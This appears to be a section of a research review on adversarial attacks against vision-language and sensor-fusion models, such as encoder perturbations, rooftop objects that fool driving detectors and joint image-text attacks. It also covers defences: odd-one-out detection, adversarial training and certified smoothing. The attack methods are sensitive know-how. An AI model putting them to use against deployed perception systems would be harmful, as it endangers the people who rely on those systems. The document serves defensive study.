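Making a model misdescribe a picture is much easier than making it give a description the attacker chose. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four small open models through the image encoder alone, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of their parameters. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, at least 93% of the descriptions no longer matched the original picture. Getting the model to describe a different, randomly chosen picture worked 41% of the time on Granite-Vision but only 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Phi would look very robust in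 a test that tried only for chosen descriptions, but it was as easy as the others to make misdescribe the original picture.

Better attacks can succeed with smaller changes to the image. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) used full access to Qwen3-VL to try to replace one picture's content with another's. They counted a success only if the model named the new object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the original was. With changes limited to 4/255, they succeeded on 38% of image pairs, and on 81% the model at least confirmed the new object. For video, the full replacement worked 36% of the time with changes limited to 1/255, a single colour level, but the attack depends on the model sampling exactly the frames that the attacker altered. Neither paper shows that its images work on models the attackers could not inspect.

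An older attack, which optimises the picture for one question, levelled off at about 24% in the same tests because its effect weakened when Zhang and colleagues asked a different question. So the accompanying text can affect how much damage an attack does. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence for this. These are its results for one model, InstructBLIP, at 8/255.

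| Task | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning (finding the right caption) | 37.8% | 1.9% |
| Naming the main object | 89.9% | 21.1% |
| Naming it, with a description in the prompt | 88.9% | 66.9% |
| General questions about a photo (VQA V2) | 76.1% | 56.3% |
| Yes-or-no questions about objects (POPE) | 82.8% | 64.6% |
| Science questions with a picture (ScienceQA) | 45.1% | 40.7% |

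The attack greatly reduces captioning performance, while question answering keeps most of its accuracy. But the description in the third row was of the correct object, which gave the model a strong hint. Another model, BLIP2-T5, was right 98.4% of the time with such a description under a far stronger attack, slightly more often than on clean images. Its image encoder was almost always wrong under that attack, so the model was evidently answering from the text.

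The ScienceQA result has a similar explanation, since the question alone is often enough to find the answer. On POPE, guessing scores about 50%, so a fall from 82.8% to 64.6% removes more than half of what the model gained from seeing the picture. The attacks also targeted the main object in each photo, and Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues found that accuracy fell less on questions about other parts of the scene. An attacker who knew the question could target the relevant part instead.

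They also ran a fairer test that didn't reveal the answer. They asked LLaVA about each of 20 candidate objects in turn, with a description of each, and took the most confident answer. Accuracy under attack rose from 48.3% to 65.3%, but clean accuracy also rose, from 87.5% to 98.4%, so the accuracy lost to the attack fell only from 39 points to 33. These models used standard image encoders, and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports much better results with hardened ones. Text alone protects a model mainly when it contains much of the answer, and a user who only asks what a picture shows supplies none of it.

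## Can redundancy be turned into a defence, and at what cost?

When an attacker alters one input, an undefended fusion model has no mechanism for identifying which one to discard. Yang and colleagues tried to solve this by adding a small network trained to detect the input that is inconsistent with the others.

### Finding the odd one out

The defence starts from an ordinary fusion model, in which a feature extractor turns each input *i* into a list of features *z*ᵢ. The odd-one-out network, *o*, takes all *k* lists and outputs *k* + 1 probabilities. There is one for each input an attacker might have altered, and a last one for the case where every input is clean. A new fusion layer runs *k* + 1 small networks side by side. Network *e*ᵢ combines every input except input *i*, and *e*ₖ₊₁ combines all of them. The layer outputs the weighted sum

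*z*(output) = *o*₁*e*₁(*z*) + … + *o*ₖ*e*ₖ(*z*) + *o*ₖ₊₁*e*ₖ₊₁(*z*).

If *o* assigns a high probability to the camera image having been altered, nearly all the weight goes to the combination that leaves the camera out. A strong enough attack can still succeed through the small weight left on the other combinations. Suppose that probability is 90%, the camera-free combination gives the right answer a score of +2, and the attack pushes that score to −10 in each of the other three. The total is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = +0.8, so the model still answers correctly. If the attack pushes the score to −20, the total is −0.2 and the model fails, even though *o* identified the attacked input correctly.

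During training, Yang and colleagues attack each input of every example in turn, against the current version of the defended model. They know which input they altered, so they use the same attacked copies to train *o* to find it and the fusion layer to answer correctly without it. They keep the feature extractors fixed, so on the driving task they train only 3.3% of the parameters. On the kitchen task, however, the trained parts are larger than the extractors (57.9 million parameters against 30.8 million).

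The results below are for adaptive white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises against all of it. For comparison, Yang and colleagues retrained an older "gating" defence, which learns how much of each input to let through. The last column shows how often *o* correctly identified the attacked input. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Task | Attacked input | Gating | Odd-one-out | Attack located |
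|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, accuracy | Video | 6.2% | 16.8% | 73.4% |
| | Motion | 14.3% | 22.1% | 88.6% |
| | Sound | 7.0% | 22.1% | 84.7% |
| Cars, average precision | Camera | 57.2 | 85.1 | 93.5% |
| | LiDAR | 46.5 | 87.8 | 98.2% |
| | Stereo depth | 41.6 | 89.8 | 98.0% |
| Film reviews, accuracy | Sound | 69.3% | 73.2% | 95.3% |
| | Video | 64.2% | 69.9% | 91.2% |
| | Text | 59.4% | 66.1% | 86.4% |

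The defended models score 1.7 to 5.5 points below models that never receive the attacked input, so better detection alone could add little. The defence does little harm on clean data. Precision for cars fell from 93.5 to 90.6, precision for pedestrians and cyclists fell slightly less, and accuracy on the other two tasks rose a little.

Detection works best where the inputs overlap most. The three driving inputs show largely the same scene, so an altered one stands out. In the kitchen videos, sound and motion often carry different information, so even clean inputs can look inconsistent. The network recognised only 66.8% of clean kitchen clips as clean.

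Yang and colleagues also replaced *o* with a random version. Kitchen accuracy under attack fell back to 0.0%, and car precision fell to between 1.1 and 17.9, so detection is essential on those tasks. On the film reviews, the random version still scored 74.5%, 61.7% and 63.0%, and under the sound attack it scored slightly higher than the real one. Most of the gain on the reviews evidently came from training on attacked inputs, although the random version did worse on clean reviews (75.4% against 82.0%).

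How good a defence looks depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Against attacks built on single-input classifiers, the gating defence kept kitchen accuracy between 22.7% and 26.3%, almost level with the odd-one-out defence at 24.5% to 27.1%. The adaptive attack separated them. It used only ten search steps, so an attacker who searched longer might do better. NIST (2025) warns that new defences often look powerful until they face an attack their designers did not foresee. It also cites a result by Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly. Limiting the attacker to one input out of three makes both tasks easier, and the odd-one-out defence depends heavily on that limit.

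### Training on attacked inputs

Full adversarial training retrains the whole model, feature extractors included. It looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(*f*(*x*₁ + δ₁, …, *x*ₖ + δₖ; θ), *y*) ].

The inner search finds the most damaging permitted change, and the outer one adjusts the model to withstand it. With several inputs, the developer must choose which of the changes δᵢ the attacker may use.

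Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared these choices in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, the revised version of their camera-and-LiDAR study. In training, they allowed changes of two colour levels per pixel, 0.3 metres per LiDAR point, or both.

Training against attacks on only one input worked surprisingly badly. Training against full-image attacks made the early-fusion detector less robust to image attacks, except at attack budgets so large that every model did very badly. It helped the late-fusion detector, but only against attacks on the full image. This image training also made both detectors much easier to fool through LiDAR. Training against LiDAR attacks protected the early-fusion detector from attacks on the full LiDAR input, but usually made it less robust to image attacks.

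The spillover may occur because a model that learns to rely less on the camera relies more on LiDAR, so attacks on LiDAR do more damage. But that would not explain why robustness to camera attacks improved so little. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a kind of overfitting, in which a detector trained against changes to every pixel becomes too cautious in its predictions. For example, one of their detectors drew a box far larger than the car it had found.

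The loss on clean data varies a lot between datasets. On Waymo, full-image training cut the early-fusion detector's score from 0.361 to 0.200. On KITTI, the same training cut it from 0.478 to 0.411, while the camera-only detector lost more, from 0.441 to 0.346. The loss on clean data is therefore not clearly worse for fusion than for a single sensor.

Joint training, with attacks on both inputs at once, removed some of these problems. The early-fusion detector became slightly more robust than the original to full-image and full-LiDAR attacks, but late fusion still did worse than the original against image attacks. Restricting the training attacks to the boxes around cars worked better in almost every case, even against attacks on the whole input. Early fusion's score on clean KITTI data also fell less, to 0.446 compared with 0.424 after unrestricted joint training.

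In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) got much better results against a narrower attack. They designed a single object to sit on the roof of any car, then simulated how it would look to both the camera and the LiDAR. The attack succeeds if the detector misses the car or reports a vehicle that isn't there.

On XENITH, a driving dataset with about 78,000 vehicles, the object succeeded 49.76% of the time. Adversarial training cut this to 14.97% and lowered clean precision by only about half a point. Adding a component that smooths the image features lowered the success rate further, to 10.82%. Compressing the images as JPEGs, which some researchers had proposed as a defence that needs little computation, barely changed the rate (49.60%).

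Most of the improvement came from missing fewer cars. The miss rate fell from 43.15% to 3.57% with both measures in place, while false detections fell only from 11.77% to 7.53%. Tu and colleagues trace these false detections partly to the way the detector matches pixels to LiDAR points. Two things that look adjacent in the image may be far apart on the road, so the detector can attach an object's image features to a distant point, and adversarial training doesn't correct that mismatch.

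The two studies use different measures, but the breadth of the attack probably explains much of the contrast. A model can learn to resist one family of rooftop objects more easily than a new change to every pixel of every image. Wang and colleagues' better results with attacks confined to car boxes are consistent with this. The drawback of a narrow defence is that it may not work against other perturbations, as Tu and colleagues warn about theirs.

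Developers can limit the computation that concerns NIST because they do not have to attack every combination of inputs separately. Joint training takes only one search per training example, and Tu and colleagues reduced the computation further by continually updating one object instead of designing a new one at each step. The more serious problem is that joint training gave Wang and colleagues so little robustness.

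### When the attacker alters several inputs

The odd-one-out network has no output for the case where two inputs are wrong. Suppose three inputs each give the right answer a score of +2, and an attacker moves two of them to −0.5. A plain average is still positive, at +0.33, so the model answers correctly. A defence that discards the input that disagrees with the other two removes the clean +2 and leaves an average of −0.5, so an attack that would have failed without the defence succeeds.

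A trained network might do better than this, because it could learn to recognise traces of an attack in the features as well as disagreement between inputs. Yang and colleagues didn't test that and left attacks on several inputs to future work. With only two inputs, even an attack on a single modality causes the problem, since a disagreement between camera and LiDAR doesn't show which one is wrong.

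NIST gives simultaneous attacks as its reason for doubting defences of this kind, and cites three works for them. All three alter only the image:

- Reference 77 is Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*. They made a captioning system produce a randomly chosen caption 95.8% of the time. The system's only input is the image, so there is no second input to attack.
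- Reference 333 is Sharma, Kalra and colleagues, in *Attend and Attack*. Their attack uses a question to work out which parts of the picture the model will look at, then alters the picture and leaves the question alone. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 33.4%.
- Reference 415 is Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*. They also kept the question fixed, and report success rates above 90%.

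These attacks alter only one modality of a two-modality system, so they are evidence for a different claim. Xu and colleagues even found that the unaltered question gives some protection, because it is hard to force an answer that doesn't fit it, such as "blue" in reply to "how many?"

NIST's claim is still true, and its reference list already included a better source for it. Yu and colleagues attacked colour and thermal camera inputs together in a study that NIST cites for another point. For vision-language models, *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) provides a clear case. Its Co-Attack method alters the image and the text together, and it improved on earlier attacks across several tasks and models.

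*VLATTACK* (2023) combines image and text changes because changing only one often fails to break the link between the two. The attack starts with a ranked list of altered sentences. It pairs the current image with the first sentence, adjusts the image for a few steps, and carries the result over to the next sentence. If 20 image steps remain and there are five sentences, each gets four. The attacker thus searches for an image and a sentence that work together, instead of only testing ready-made pairs.

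How much an attacker gains by targeting a second sensor depends on how weak the first one is. When Tu and colleagues optimised the rooftop object only for its effect on the camera, it succeeded 28.43% of the time on KITTI, and optimising for both sensors raised this to 34.68%. On XENITH, optimising for both raised the success rate only from 49.59% to 49.76%, because the camera was already weak enough to attack alone.

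Tu and colleagues also compared their fusion detector with a LiDAR-only one, which an earlier rooftop attack fooled 32.60% of the time on XENITH. An object optimised only against LiDAR fooled the fusion detector 15.33% of the time, but one optimised against both sensors fooled it 49.76% of the time. On KITTI the gap was small, at 34.68% for fusion and 33.23% for LiDAR alone. Both sensors detect a physical object, so an attacker who can choose its colours as well as its shape can attack the second channel with little extra effort.

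### What a proof can cover

The results so far cover only attacks that someone has tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the answer. *MMCert* (2024) presents the first certified defence for multimodal models. The defence runs an ordinary model many times, each time on a small random sample of every input, and combines the predictions.

An attacker can only affect samples that contain a changed element. Suppose two inputs, such as the pixels of a colour image and a depth image, have 10,000 elements each, and every sample keeps 100 elements of each. If the attacker changes 10 elements of one input, about 90.4% of the samples are unaffected. If the attacker changes 10 elements of both, about 81.8% are unaffected (0.9043 × 0.9043), so at most 18.2% of the votes can change. Each changed vote can move from the leading answer to a rival, which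 reduces the lead by two votes, so the answer is safe whenever it leads by more than 36.4 percentage points.

This kind of guarantee holds under simultaneous attacks and doesn't need a majority of inputs to be clean. But it covers only attackers who change a limited number of elements. The classic perturbation shifts every pixel slightly, so every sample contains altered pixels and the guarantee gives no protection. The model also has to work from a small fraction of each input and run many times for one answer.

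In tests on road segmentation and emotion recognition, *MMCert* significantly outperformed a multi-input extension of randomized ablation, a certified defence for single-input models. *MMCert*'s guarantee works mainly because a picture usually remains readable after losing most of its pixels, and redundancy *between* inputs contributes little. In the example above, the second input weakened the guarantee because it gave the attacker 10 more elements to change.

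### Defences for vision-language models

Since the inputs of a vision-language model rarely overlap, one option is to harden the image encoder on its own. In a typical version, the developer retrains the encoder φ so that an altered picture yields nearly the same features as the original encoder φ₀ gives for the clean one:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(*x* + δ; θ) − φ₀(*x*)‖² ].

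Adversarially training only the image encoder leaves the language model unchanged, which saves compute. Because this trains a single modality, any gain, such as the one that *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports, comes from a stronger image channel and not from redundancy. Accuracy on clean images will probably fall somewhat, because an encoder that ignores tiny changes may also miss fine detail. NIST notes the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness for AI systems in general.

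Hardening is also better suited to preventing misdescription than jailbreaks, because the training covers only changes up to ε and a jailbreaker doesn't have to stay within that limit.

A developer could also check whether the image and the text are consistent. But the text often doesn't describe the image, and a jailbreaker can make the two agree. The developer could instead have a second model describe the image and compare its description with the first model's, but both models would receive the same altered pixels, and an attacker who knows about the check can optimise against both.

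Comparing models' final outputs may be a poor way to find an attack. Yang and colleagues' odd-one-out network located 73.4% to 88.6% of the attacks on kitchen videos when it was given the internal features of separate single-input models, but only 41.3% to 54.7% when it was given their outputs.
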